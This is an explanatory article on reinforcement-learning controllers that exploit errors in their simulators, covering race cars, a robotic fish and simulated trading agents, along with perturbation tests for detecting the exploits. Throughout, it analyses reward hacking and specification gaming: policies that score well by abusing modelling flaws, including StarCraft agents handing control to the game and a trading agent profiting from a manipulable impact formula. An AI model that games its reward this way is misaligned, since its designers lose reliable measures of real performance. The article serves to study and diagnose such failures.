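# How controllers trained in simulation exploit wrong simulator parameters, and how perturbing the parameters exposes it

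## What it means for a controller to exploit its simulator

A controller is a rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. It might turn joint angles into motor commands, or prices into buy and sell orders. Engineers write many controllers by hand, but in reinforcement learning a computer finds the rule by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula chosen by the designer gives each step a score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the rule so that behaviour that brought more reward becomes more frequent. The learned rule is called the policy. Its return is the total reward it collects in one run of the task, called an episode, usually averaged over many episodes.

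Most of this training happens in simulators because trial and error takes a great many trials. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), gives the usual reasons: training in simulation is safe, costs a fraction of real data collection, runs faster than real time, and can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a one-eighth-scale race car in 400 simulated copies at once, for 120 million steps of 0.05 seconds, or about 69 days of continuous driving. They recorded 36 minutes of real driving to build the simulator.

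### Return in the simulator and return in the world

A simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action. Its formulas contain numbers that must be chosen, such as the friction between tyre and road, the mass of a robot's leg, the delay between a command and the motor's response, or how far an order moves the price in a simulated market. These numbers are the simulator parameters, and the value used in training is the nominal value. A parameter is misspecified when its nominal value differs from the value in the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that properties such as friction and inertia can be hard to measure and can change over time, so some misspecification is normal. A learned simulator, a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the next state, also has errors, but they are errors in its predictions rather than in the value of a physical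 parameter.

Let J(π, θ) be the return of policy π in a world with parameters θ. Let θ₀ be the nominal values and θ₁ the true ones. Training looks for the policy π₀ with the highest J(π, θ₀), but that policy's return in deployment is J(π₀, θ₁). The training procedure never refers to θ₁, so a policy that does well at θ₀ for reasons peculiar to θ₀ cannot be distinguished during training from one that is good at the task.

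Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two discrepancies. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The "performance gap", also known as the sim-to-real gap, is the difference in return for a given policy, |J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π₀, θ₁)| in the notation above. They add that engineers can't remove the reality gap entirely and don't need to, since a policy may tolerate the remaining differences. But they also warn that a policy can score well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies".

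### A car on a bend

Suppose a car has to take a flat bend of radius 50 m as fast as it can. At speed v it needs a sideways acceleration of v²/50 to stay on the circle, and the tyres can supply at most friction × 9.8 m/s². The top safe speed is therefore

v = √(friction × 9.8 × 50).

Let the return be the car's speed if it stays on the road, and a large negative number if it does not.

An engineer sets the simulated friction to 0.9, which puts the cornering limit at 21.0 m/s. In this simulator, the return increases with speed until the car exceeds the limit and crashes, so the best policy drives at exactly 21.0 m/s. Leaving a safety margin would only reduce the return. But the true friction is 0.7, and the true limit is 18.5 m/s. At 21.0 m/s, the car needs 8.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay in the bend and gets at most 6.9. The tightest circle it can hold at that speed has a radius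 of 64 m, which is too wide for the bend, so the car leaves the road.

If the engineer had assumed 0.6, the car would have driven at 17.1 m/s and stayed on the road. It would have gone 1.4 m/s slower than necessary, which adds about a third of a second on a quarter-circle.

The optimiser chooses a speed at the limit of grip because the return is highest there. The simulated friction value sets that limit, so any error in it passes straight into the policy. A simulated friction of 0.69 makes the car 0.13 m/s slower than it could be, while 0.71 puts it past the limit. (Outside this idealised example, an overestimate that small would probably do no harm, because a real road has some width and real tyres begin to slide gradually.) An error is optimistic if it makes the task easier or more rewarding in the simulator than in reality. Optimistic errors do more harm here because exceeding the limit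 causes a crash, whereas staying below it only makes the lap slower. Optimisation also has a statistical bias towards optimistic errors, even when the simulator's errors are not optimistic on average.

This asymmetry occurs in tasks where return drops sharply on one side of the best action. Where return falls gradually on both sides, a small optimistic error may reduce it no more than a small pessimistic one. Pessimism also reduces return. With a simulated friction of 0.1, for example, the car would go round at only 7 m/s. Its sim-to-real gap would still be zero, because it would do the same in reality as in simulation. A small gap shows that the simulator predicted the policy's return correctly, but not whether a much better policy existed.

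Training a policy to tolerate wrong parameters can make it slower, as happened with the real race car. Czechmanowski and colleagues wanted a model of the car that was "difficult or near impossible to exploit", so they added domain randomisation, which means training one policy on many parameter values drawn from a chosen distribution. As they widened the random variation in friction, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less from the track. They attribute this to the policy's lack of memory, which meant it could not work out how slippery the current surface was and had to drive in a way that would work on all of them. More randomisation was not always safer, because when they varied all the vehicle's parameters instead of friction alone, the car was slower and also strayed further. A stricter remedy replaces the distribution with an uncertainty set, a set of possible dynamics, and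 trains the policy against the worst member. With friction anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, a car trained this way would take the bend at 17.1 m/s.

### Wrong parameters, fragile policies and exploits

Not every failure after deployment is an exploit, and not every wrong parameter leads to a failure.

A parameter can be wrong without being exploited. The car's mass does not appear in the formula for the bend, because a heavier car needs more sideways force and its tyres supply proportionally more. An engineer could enter double the true mass and the best speed would not change. A physical robotic fish is a less clear-cut example. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a swimming policy on a motor model with no delay and a position gain of 800 (the gain sets how stiffly the motor pulls towards its commanded angle). When they later measured the motor,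 they found a gain of 5.41 and a delay of about 14 milliseconds. By then the policy had controlled the fish in an outdoor pool, where it came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials. They did not compare it with a policy trained on the correct motor model, so the error may have made the fish swim worse, but it could still reach targets.

A policy can also be fragile without exploiting its simulator. Suppose a car trained at the correct friction of 0.7 drives at 18.5 m/s, which is the right speed for the dry road but leaves no margin. If a shower lowers the friction to 0.65 and the limit to 17.8 m/s, the car leaves the road, even though no simulator error contributed to the return it earned in training.

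A controller exploits its simulator when it increases its return through behaviour that is rewarded only because the simulator is wrong. For example, 2.5 m/s of the car's simulated 21.0 m/s comes only from the incorrect parameter value of 0.9. The word "exploit" does not imply intent. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the return, whether the gain comes from skill or from an error in the simulated physics.

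An exploit can carry the right behaviour too far, as on the bend, or it can change the behaviour itself, as seems to have happened with the fish. The fish's simulator computes thrust from the tail's speed at each instant, which is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency, so halving the stroke and doubling the frequency leaves the simulated thrust unchanged. A policy with direct control of the motor converged on a tiny, rapid flutter. Maloney and colleagues had fitted the fluid model to tail beats between 1 and 4 Hz, but only 44% of the power in the flutter's tail movement lay below 4 Hz, against 92% in the data used for the fit. They then had the policy steer a signal generator with a ceiling on its frequency, which raised the share to 97% in simulation. The flutter remains a suspected exploit because nobody had checked the simulated thrust against real water outside the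 fitted band, and they never ran the fluttering policy on the real fish.

So the size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does. The motor gain was wrong by a factor of about 150 and the fish still swam, while a fluid model that was adequate for ordinary strokes could be exploited at frequencies where nobody had tested it. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) says that reinforcement learning "finds the region where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour". Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that learned simulators are usually trained to minimise average prediction error, but a policy's return depends on the errors along the path it takes, and optimisation determines that path. A simulator can be accurate on 99% of transitions and still fail on one that a policy can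 learn to visit repeatedly. The paper proposes judging a simulator by the policy for which real and simulated return differ most, and training it to shrink that difference.

### The perturbation test

A perturbation test checks whether a policy depends on a parameter by changing the parameter and running the policy again without further training. *Sim2Act* (2026), a paper on training decision policies inside learned simulators, similarly defines robustness as the sensitivity of a policy's performance to structured changes in the simulator's predictions. The test gives the following results for three cars on the bend.

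| Policy | Friction 0.6 | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.8 | Friction 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1 m/s (trained at 0.6) | stays on | stays on | stays on | stays on |
| 18.5 m/s (trained at 0.7) | leaves road | stays on | stays on | stays on |
| 21.0 m/s (trained at 0.9) | leaves road | leaves road | leaves road | stays on |

The cars trained at friction 0.7 and 0.9 each fail once friction drops far enough below the training value. The car trained at 0.9 is an exploiter, and the other merely fragile, only because the road's true friction is 0.7. The test can't determine the true friction, so someone has to measure it or at least put bounds on it.

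In *TC-Driver*, Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on simulated race cars. They set up three controllers around a tyre friction of about 1.05, then ran each for 21 laps with friction about 0.2 lower, which by the bend formula cuts the safe cornering speed by roughly 10%. A learned policy with no planned route to follow crashed in 20 laps. Model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead by optimising over a model of the car, crashed in 8; its model still used the old friction value. TC-Driver, a learned policy that follows a racing line computed in advance, crashed in 3, but its completed laps averaged 53.5 seconds, against 46.3 for model-predictive control. The conventional planner also crashed, which suggests that the weakness comes from optimising against a wrong model, with or without learning.

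These crash rates do not establish exploitation. The comparison does not include a crash rate for the same track at the original friction. The policy that crashed 20 times also crashed in 38% of its runs on three unfamiliar tracks where the friction was correct, so some of its failures may be due to poor driving in general.

Researchers also use a perturbed simulator in place of the real world. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define the sim-to-real problem as transfer between two domains with the same rewards and different dynamics, and neither has to be physical. Their "real" robots were simulated, one with a torso 15% heavier than in training and another with a torso 27% heavier. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but the "real" world then differs from the simulator only in ways the experimenters thought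 of. Karnan and colleagues concede that methods developed this way may not work on physical robots.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Simulator exploitation resembles the wider phenomenon of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which an agent obtains high reward through behaviour that its designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such cases and other surprises from machine learning, divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent scores well by the stated rules while missing their purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. The usual remedy is to change the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second.

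Both kinds turned up in one set of combat tasks built on the video game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, some of which grow back. This flawed reward led the learned policies to repeatedly let the shields recover and shoot at them again instead of finishing the enemy off. In other experiments on the same tasks, the agents left the area in which the software gave them control of their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, which raised the reward. The developers changed how the software handled the boundary.

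When a policy exploits a wrong friction value, the flaw is in the environment rather than the reward. The designer wants the car to take the bend fast without crashing, and the reward function reflects that. If it rewarded speed and had no penalty for crashing, the car would leave the road even in a perfect simulator, and correcting the friction value would not help.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds fuzzy, because rewards and environments together specify a task. If the StarCraft developers had penalised agents for handing over control, the same behaviour would have counted as a case of flawed reward. Similarly, an engineer who learns that the road on the bend is slippery can lower the simulated friction to 0.7, or leave it at 0.9 and penalise any speed above 18.5 m/s. With either change, the car takes the bend at 18.5 m/s.

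## Market impact: a trading agent that profits from the impact formula

In the bend example, the simulator had one wrong number. A simulator can also use a formula with the wrong form, and simulated markets give an example simple enough to check by hand.

Buying a large number of shares pushes the price up, and selling a large number pushes it down. This effect is called market impact, and a trading simulator needs a formula for it. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market whose formula lets a trader buy shares and resell them at an expected profit without knowing where the price is heading. They wanted to know whether a learning agent discovers this profit more reliably than a conventional optimiser that must first estimate the formula's parameters from data.

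### Temporary and permanent impact

The simulated market runs for T = 21 steps. At step t the trader buys v units of a share, or sells if v is negative. Two equations set the prices:

market price after the step = market price before it + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + random noise

price the trader pays or receives = market price before the step + κ × v

The θ term is the permanent impact, which stays in the market price and affects every later trade. The κ term is the temporary impact, an extra cost that falls only on the current trade. Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, traces this division to early papers by Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss and says most practitioners use it. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is the market's volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001, δ to 0.1 and κ to 0.0003, and capped each order at 15 units.

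The exponent δ sets the shape of the permanent impact. If δ is 1, impact is linear, so doubling an order doubles the price move. If δ is below 1, impact is concave, and each extra unit in an order moves the price less than the one before. At δ = 0.1, doubling an order increases the price move by only 7%.

The trader must make a round trip, starting and ending with no shares. Any expected profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price, because the random noise averages to zero.

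### How small purchases and large sales make a profit

Tsaknaki and colleagues first consider plans with only two order sizes, one for buying and one for selling, and derive the best sizes for any given number of purchases. With their parameters, the best such plan buys 0.184 units in each of the first 18 steps and sells 1.101 units in each of the last three. The figures below come from recalculating the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper. Prices are relative to the starting price.

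| | 18 purchases | 3 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each order | 0.184 | 1.101 |
| Total traded | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Permanent price move per order | +0.000084 | −0.000101 |
| Average market price before the order | +0.000717 | +0.001418 |
| Temporary cost per unit | 0.000055 | 0.000330 |
| Average price paid or received | +0.000773 | +0.001088 |

Each sale is six times as large as each purchase but moves the price only 1.2 times as far. The 18 purchases together raise the price by 0.00152. The trader then sells near the top, and the three sales together lower the price by only 0.00030.

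Before temporary costs, the trader sells each unit for 0.00070 more than it paid, a gain of 0.00232 on 3.30 units. Subtracting temporary costs of 0.00127 leaves an expected profit of 0.00104. The price ends 0.0012 above its starting point, so the formula produces a lasting price change even though the trader's net buying is zero.

This is a small-scale pump-and-dump. A trader who instead sells in small orders and then buys back in large ones makes the same expected profit.

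Part of the gain comes from each order trading at the price before its own permanent impact. But the same plan would still earn 0.00043 if every order paid its full permanent impact as well as the temporary cost.

### Changing the cost and the curve

The perturbation test works on this plan as it did on the cars. With the order sizes held fixed, the profit falls as κ rises and reaches zero when κ is 1.82 times its assumed value. The profit also falls as the impact curve straightens, reaching zero at a δ of about 0.39 and becoming a loss of 0.00106 when impact is linear. The best policy in the linear market is not to trade, so the whole loss is avoidable, which helps distinguish exploitation from ordinary modelling error.

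The two parameters have very different effects if the trader can replan. If the simulator's designer doubles κ, the best two-speed plan buys 0.085 units at a time instead of 0.184 and still earns 0.00045. The gain from concave impact grows as order size to the power 1.1, whereas the temporary cost grows as order size squared, so the gain is larger for small enough orders, however high κ is. Raising κ therefore shrinks the exploit without removing it, and so would training against the worst-case impact if the cases varied only κ.

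A more realistic temporary cost would not remove the exploit either. *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) analysed large orders from Citigroup's US trading desks and found that temporary impact grew as the 3/5 power of the trading rate. In the simulated market, the total cost would then grow as order size to the power 1.6, so it would still shrink faster than the gain as orders get smaller.

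Tsaknaki and colleagues ran a related test on the optimiser. They computed its best plan from a wrong value of δ, θ or κ, then calculated what the plan would earn under the true value. Expected cash was highest with little or no error and fell as the error grew. They report no such test for the trained agent.

### Formulas that rule out the profit

A round trip with a positive expected profit is called a price manipulation or a dynamic arbitrage. Researchers were studying which impact formulas allow one before learning agents were used in this area. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, proved that a permanent impact formula that stays the same over time must be linear to rule out such profits, provided the trader can trade often enough. Temporary impact may take a more general form.

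Their proof constructs a profitable trade for each way a formula can be nonlinear. If purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, the trader buys many times and then sells many times. If six purchases of one unit move the price more than one purchase of six, the trader buys one unit at a time and sells six at a time. The gain grows with the square of the number of orders, while the temporary costs grow only in proportion to that number, so with enough orders the gain exceeds the costs.

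Linear permanent impact is not quite sufficient. Huberman and Stanzl also give a condition on what the trader pays: the immediate impact of an order must be at least half its permanent impact, and purchases and sales must have equal and opposite effects. In the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues with δ set to 1, a few lines of algebra reduce the expected cash from any round trip to

(θ/2 − κ) × the sum of the squared order sizes.

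The profit from a round trip can't be positive if κ is at least θ/2. Here κ is six times θ/2, so every round trip loses money. The formula gives the loss of 0.00106 for the two-speed plan.

A trading agent can still exploit linear impact if the strength of the impact changes over time. Suppose a share costs 10, each share bought in the first two steps raises the price by 1, and orders in the third step have no effect on the price. A trader buys one share at 11 and another at 12, then sells both at 12 for a profit of 1. Huberman and Stanzl use a general version of this example to show that traders can manipulate a market whose liquidity improves too quickly. The same fault could arise in a simulator that varies liquidity over the day.

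Impact in real markets also fades after a trade, and many models include this decay. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, showed that such a model can rule out price manipulation only if the shape of its impact curve is compatible with the speed of decay. Exponential decay is compatible only with linear impact. For other shapes, he derived inequalities that a model must satisfy, but *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) found models that satisfied them and still allowed manipulation. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) described the exact conditions for one common family of models as an open problem, and *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (2026) continues work on related questions.

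The linearity requirement is awkward for anyone building a simulator because measurements of overall market impact often suggest a concave curve, as *FlowOE* (2025), a paper on learning to execute large orders, points out. A simulator can reproduce that curve without allowing the exploit if it follows Guéant in making permanent impact depend on how much the trader has already traded as well as on the current order. The first units bought move the price most, and later units move it less. Selling them takes the price back down the same curve, so the price returns to its starting point whenever the trader's net purchases return to zero. The whole order can then have the familiar square-root impact with no profitable round trip.

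Guéant's proof assumes continuous trading. A simulator with discrete steps would also have to charge each order for the price movement it causes along the curve, or the agent could regain some of the profit. Mastromatteo, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014) instead derive square-root impact from a model of the buy and sell orders waiting in the market, and prove that their model is also free of price manipulation.

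### The learning agent and the optimisers

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method that trains two neural networks. The actor takes in the trader's holdings, the time and the current price, and outputs the size of the next order. The critic estimates the reward that order will bring, and training adjusts the actor towards orders that the critic rates highly. Random noise added to the orders makes the agent try different sizes, and the noise shrinks as training proceeds. After 500 episodes of training without being given the impact formula, the agent settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything at the last step.

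The researchers compared it with a numerical optimiser, which they started from 500 random plans because the problem has many local optima. One version used the true parameters, another used estimates from 500 simulated orders, and a third used estimates from 5,000. Each method then traded in 1,000 new simulations. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the versions with estimated parameters. The results below are mean profits in units of 0.0001.

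| Trader | σ = 0.002 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed plan, true parameters | 13 | 14 | 32 |
| Optimiser, true parameters | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Optimiser, estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Optimiser, estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At the two lower volatilities, the agent's profit was statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.001 and p = 0.01). It earned far less than the optimiser with the true parameters, but it traded in small amounts, so its results varied much less and a small profit was easier to detect. The best plan that buys for 20 steps and sells in one would earn 5.1 on average, so the agent did about as well as its pattern of trading allows.

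The paper's text and results table disagree in two places. According to the text, the two-speed plan and the optimiser with 5,000 orders also made statistically significant profits at σ = 0.003. In the table, the two-speed plan has a p-value of 0.07, and the optimiser's result differed significantly from zero in only 5% of repetitions, about what chance would produce. The agent was therefore the only method with a significant profit at that volatility. According to the text, the optimiser that beat the agent at σ = 0.002 was the one with 500 orders, but in the table it was the one with 5,000.

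At the highest volatility, no method made a reliable profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that volatility prevents the exploitation, which is true for a trader who has to estimate the parameters. For the two-speed plan with true parameters, volatility only makes the profit harder to detect. The plan's expected profit is 10.4 at every volatility, and the 13, 14 and 32 in the table are noisy measurements of it. At σ = 0.0168, it would take about 80,000 simulations, rather than 1,000, to expect a result two standard errors above zero.

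That setting may also be too noisy. The researchers took Microsoft's daily volatility in April 2018 and scaled it to 0.39 days, the average duration of a large order, but the price equation applies the full amount at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the whole order, the volatility would be about 0.0037 per step, close to the middle setting.

### Why the estimated parameters lost so much money

The loss of 1,071 at the lowest volatility is striking because the optimiser had the correct formula and only needed to estimate its parameters. A likely cause is that it underestimated the temporary cost of trading, κ, and so traded too much. The paper's table gives an estimate for κ of 0.0001 from 500 orders at this volatility, against a true value of 0.0003.

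An underestimate of that size explains only a small part of the loss. With κ set to 0.0001, the best two-speed plan buys 0.62 units at a time, more than three times the right amount, and loses about 58 in the table's units under the true cost.

The following is an inference from the published figures. The estimate of κ has a standard error of 0.0002, so if estimates are normally distributed around the true value of 0.0003, about 7 in 100 will be negative. If κ were negative, trading would itself make money, so an optimiser given a negative estimate would trade as much as possible in every step. If it kept to the paper's limit of 15 units, it would buy 15 units in each of ten steps, sell 15 in each of the other ten, and lose about 1.3 per repetition. Seven such losses in 100 repetitions would produce an average loss of about 900.

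The same reasoning fits the other large losses. With 500 orders, about 16% of estimates should be negative at σ = 0.003 and 43% at σ = 0.0168, which implies average losses of about 2,100 and 5,700, compared with reported losses of 2,562 and 5,942. With 5,000 orders, the calculation gives about 3,600 at the highest volatility, compared with a reported 4,082. At the two lower volatilities, negative estimates should almost never occur with 5,000 orders, and the large losses disappear. The predictions are all somewhat low, as expected, because estimates just above zero also cause excessive trading.

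If this is right, the optimiser with estimated parameters clearly exploited its simulator. The model contained an optimistic error, and the optimiser found the plan that profited most from it, but that plan failed in the market the model was meant to represent. Requiring κ to be positive would remove the worst cases.

It would also make the comparison with the learning agent fairer. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can outperform the model-based approach given the same amount of data, but the two methods received different information. The regression used only the starting, final and average prices of each order, so noise accumulated over 21 steps. The agent received the price at every step, and its reward included the exact temporary cost. A model-based trader with the same step-by-step prices could calculate κ from a single trade, because the simulated market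 adds no noise between the price before a trade and the price the trader pays.

### What the agent was rewarded for

The training reward raises a separate problem. Tsaknaki and colleagues give the reward at each step as

price × v − κ × v².

Buying costs money, so a reward that tracked cash would begin with a minus sign. The printed formula has no minus sign, so it rewards the agent for buying. The researchers note that the order with the highest immediate reward is always a purchase, and they use this to explain why the agent learned to buy first. In an appendix they add the minus sign, and the agent then sold for most of the episode, which is equally profitable in this market.

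Over a round trip, the printed reward counts the gain from market impact as a loss. The two-speed plan earns 0.00104 in cash, but its rewards add up to about −0.0036, ignoring the slight discount training applies to later rewards. An agent that maximised the printed reward over whole round trips would avoid the plan. It seems more likely that the agent bought because each purchase brought an immediate reward, and sold at the end because the rules required it to hold no shares. Buying slowly and selling all at once makes money in a market with concave impact if the amounts are small enough.

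On this reading, the agent's cash profit comes from the impact formula, but training may not have selected the behaviour for that reason. The code may also differ from the printed equation. Training the agent with δ = 1 would help settle the question. If it still bought for 20 steps and sold at the last, now at a loss, the pattern would not depend on the concave impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues report no such run.

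### A danger to markets or a fault in the formula

Tsaknaki and colleagues read their result as a warning about real markets. They argue that where a market allows manipulation, an agent rewarded for profit may learn to manipulate it even if nobody intended that, though they do not claim that reinforcement learning creates the opportunity. They call for reward functions and market rules that take this risk into account.

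Real markets may well be open to manipulation in ways that an impact formula leaves out. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe earlier work by Takanobu Mizuta (2020), in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump in an artificial market of trend-following traders. The scheme's profit depended on other traders reacting to price changes. *Optimal attacks*, an undated working paper, describes how a trader can also profit by moving a published price across a threshold at which some investors have to buy or sell. The paper argues that this can happen even in a market that satisfies Huberman and Stanzl's condition.

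The other reading is that the agent profited from an error in the simulator. The evidence that Tsaknaki and colleagues cite for concave impact concerns the immediate effect of individual trades, but the exploit works only if the permanent effect is concave. Huberman and Stanzl considered the same two readings in 2004, after several empirical papers had fitted nonlinear impact curves. They wrote that the curves, taken literally, implied that traders could manipulate prices, but that the papers may have been wrong to treat immediate and permanent impact as the same thing, or to assume that impact does not change over time.

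The profit depends heavily on δ. Guéant notes that Almgren and colleagues, whose estimation method Tsaknaki and colleagues adapted, fitted a nearly linear curve to permanent impact. Other researchers find that the impact of whole orders is closer to a square-root curve, which Guéant's formula can reproduce without allowing arbitrage. Even if the square root applied to each separate trade (δ = 0.5), with the other parameters unchanged, the best two-speed plan would earn about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth of its profit at δ = 0.1.

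The agent was tested in the same simulated market it was trained in, so the experiment can't show which of the two readings is right. It shows that an agent can learn a trading pattern that profits from concave permanent impact. Whether that pattern would make money on an exchange depends on how real prices respond to a run of small purchases followed by a large sale. The artefact reading is more plausible for this formula, because almost any trader could profit from such a curve by splitting purchases and bunching sales, and the formula includes no other traders who might notice and respond.

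## Stock-trading agents trained as if their orders did not move prices

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained their agent in a market whose prices responded to its orders, though probably by the wrong formula. Many trading simulators leave out this response. Abbade and Costa (2026) report in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* that most open-source environments for testing trading agents treat the cost of trading as negligible or fixed. In effect, the market-impact coefficient is a simulator parameter with a nominal value of zero, which makes trading large amounts look more profitable than it would be in a real market.

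### Replaying recorded prices

Such simulators usually replay historical prices. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on stock portfolios, includes a short example program. At each step, the program reads today's and tomorrow's closing prices from a table, subtracts a trading cost from the agent's cash, and values the agent's holdings at tomorrow's price. The order affects the cash and holdings but not the price. In such a simulator, an agent could buy more shares than traders sold in total that day without changing the next price.

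Historical data cannot show how the market would respond to an agent's orders because it records only what happened without the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains that replaying the data leaves out how a large order uses up the best prices on offer and how other traders react to the change in the queue of waiting orders. More detailed data solves only part of the problem. The simulator in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) matches its agents against individual recorded orders, but the recorded traders never change their prices or withdraw. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to assuming the agents' orders have a negligible effect on prices.

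Many simulators charge a trading fee. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Quantitative Trading* (Sun, Wang and An, 2021) defines it as the price times the number of shares times a fixed rate. A common rate is 0.1% (10 basis points). Each share then costs the same to trade however large the order is, so an agent has no reason to keep its orders small or spread them over several days. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that under such assumptions an algorithm can learn "simulator shortcuts", including patterns of turnover (the fraction of the portfolio traded in a day) that would change the market's response.

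### A flat cost against the square-root law

Abbade and Costa write the square-root law for the impact of whole orders as

price change = Y × σ × √(order size / average daily volume),

where σ is the share's daily volatility and Y is a coefficient that usually lies between 0.5 and 1.

Suppose Y is 1, volatility is 2%, and investors trade $1 billion of the share each day. An agent has a signal that the price will rise by 12 basis points. The table counts only the cost of buying and treats the whole price change as that cost.

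| Order, share of daily volume | Flat cost (bp) | Square-root cost (bp) | Profit under flat cost | Profit under square-root cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($1 million) | 10 | 6.3 | $200 | $570 |
| 0.16% ($1.6 million) | 10 | 8 | $320 | $640 |
| 0.25% ($2.5 million) | 10 | 10 | $500 | $500 |
| 1% ($10 million) | 10 | 20 | $2,000 | −$8,000 |

Under the flat cost, the signal is worth 2 basis points at any size, so the best policy is to place the largest order the simulator allows. If the signal reverses the next day, the best policy sells everything again. Under the square-root law, profit peaks at 0.16% of daily volume and becomes a loss above 0.36%. (An agent that buys gradually pays less than the final price on its earlier shares. Its average cost is about two-thirds of the full price change, or 13 basis points for the largest order, which still exceeds the value of the signal.)

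The flat cost is also too high for orders below 0.25% of daily volume. Replacing it with a realistic cost makes large orders more expensive and small ones cheaper, which complicates any comparison between agents trained with the flat cost and agents trained with the realistic one.

### Five algorithms under two cost models

Abbade and Costa built three trading environments and trained agents in each under a flat trading cost of 10 basis points and under one that depends on order size. In the stock-trading environment, the agent chooses how much of each share to buy or sell. In the portfolio environment, it chooses what fraction of its money to hold in each share. The margin environment also allows borrowing and betting on falling prices. The agents traded NASDAQ 100 shares, using daily data from 2010 to January 2026. The researchers compared five standard learning algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG,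 SAC and TD3) but left TD3 out of the margin environment.

The size-dependent cost follows the Almgren-Chriss model, not the square-root law. For each dollar traded, the agent pays

5 basis points + (α/2 + β) × σ × (order size / average daily volume),

where α sets the permanent impact and β the temporary impact. The permanent shift in the price then fades, by default halving every five trading days.

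The table shows results on later data that the agents had not trained on. "Tuned" means the researchers searched for good training settings.

| Agent | Return, flat cost | Return, Almgren-Chriss | Daily turnover | Trading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock trading, TD3, untuned | 22% | 18% | 19% → 1% | $200,000 → $8,000 a day |
| Stock trading, PPO, tuned | 34% | 25% | 1.3% → 1.1% | down 55% |
| Stock trading, TD3, tuned | 24% | 30% | 4% → 3% | down 13% |
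| Portfolio, TD3, tuned | 26% | 32% | 1.51% → 1.77% | down about 15% |
| Margin, PPO, untuned | 15% | 9% | about 3% in both | down 40% |

The untuned TD3 agent shows the expected behaviour most clearly. Under the flat cost, it traded almost a fifth of its portfolio every day, in orders that averaged 1% of a stock's daily trading volume. Under the Almgren-Chriss cost, its average order fell to 0.2%.

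The cost model also changed which algorithm looked best, so a researcher who chose one under the flat cost could pick the wrong one. In the portfolio environment, TD3 came last under the flat cost and first under Almgren-Chriss, while PPO fell from 31% to 28%. In the margin environment, every agent did worse than an equal-weighted NASDAQ 100 fund. The Sharpe ratio there (average return divided by its variability) rose from −2.1 to 0.3 for DDPG and fell from −0.5 to −1.2 for SAC.

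But trading costs fell partly because the agents were charged less per dollar traded, not only because they behaved better. The tuned PPO agent's costs fell by 55% while its turnover fell by only about 15%, so it must have paid about 5.3 basis points per dollar traded instead of 10. This lower rate, which is close to the formula's minimum charge, accounts for most of its saving. The same must be true of PPO in the margin environment, where turnover hardly changed. The untuned TD3 agent saved mostly by trading less, since its turnover fell by a factor of about 19 and its costs by a factor of 25.

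A realistic cost model did not prevent overtrading on its own, either. Under the Almgren-Chriss model, untuned PPO's orders in the stock-trading environment still grew from about 1% to 2.4% of daily volume during training, and its turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9%. With tuning, orders ended at 0.65% of daily volume and turnover at 1.47%.

Abbade and Costa evaluated each agent only under the cost model it had trained on. They did not run a perturbation test, in which the flat-cost agents would have traded unchanged under the cost model where orders move prices. PPO's returns of 34% and 25% therefore come from two different policies, and the drop between them does not measure how much the flat-cost policy would have lost in a market that responds to its orders.

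The untuned TD3 agent paid $200,000 a day at 10 basis points, so it traded about $200 million a day. With a daily turnover of 19%, its portfolio was roughly $1 billion. Under the square-root law, at 2% volatility, an order of 1% of daily volume would cost between 10 and 20 basis points, depending on the coefficient Y. The true cost would then be one to two times the amount charged, and the extra cost would reduce the annual return by up to about five percentage points. The high turnover therefore looks like a response to the flat cost, but how much of the profit was false depends on Y, which researchers know only to within a factor of two.

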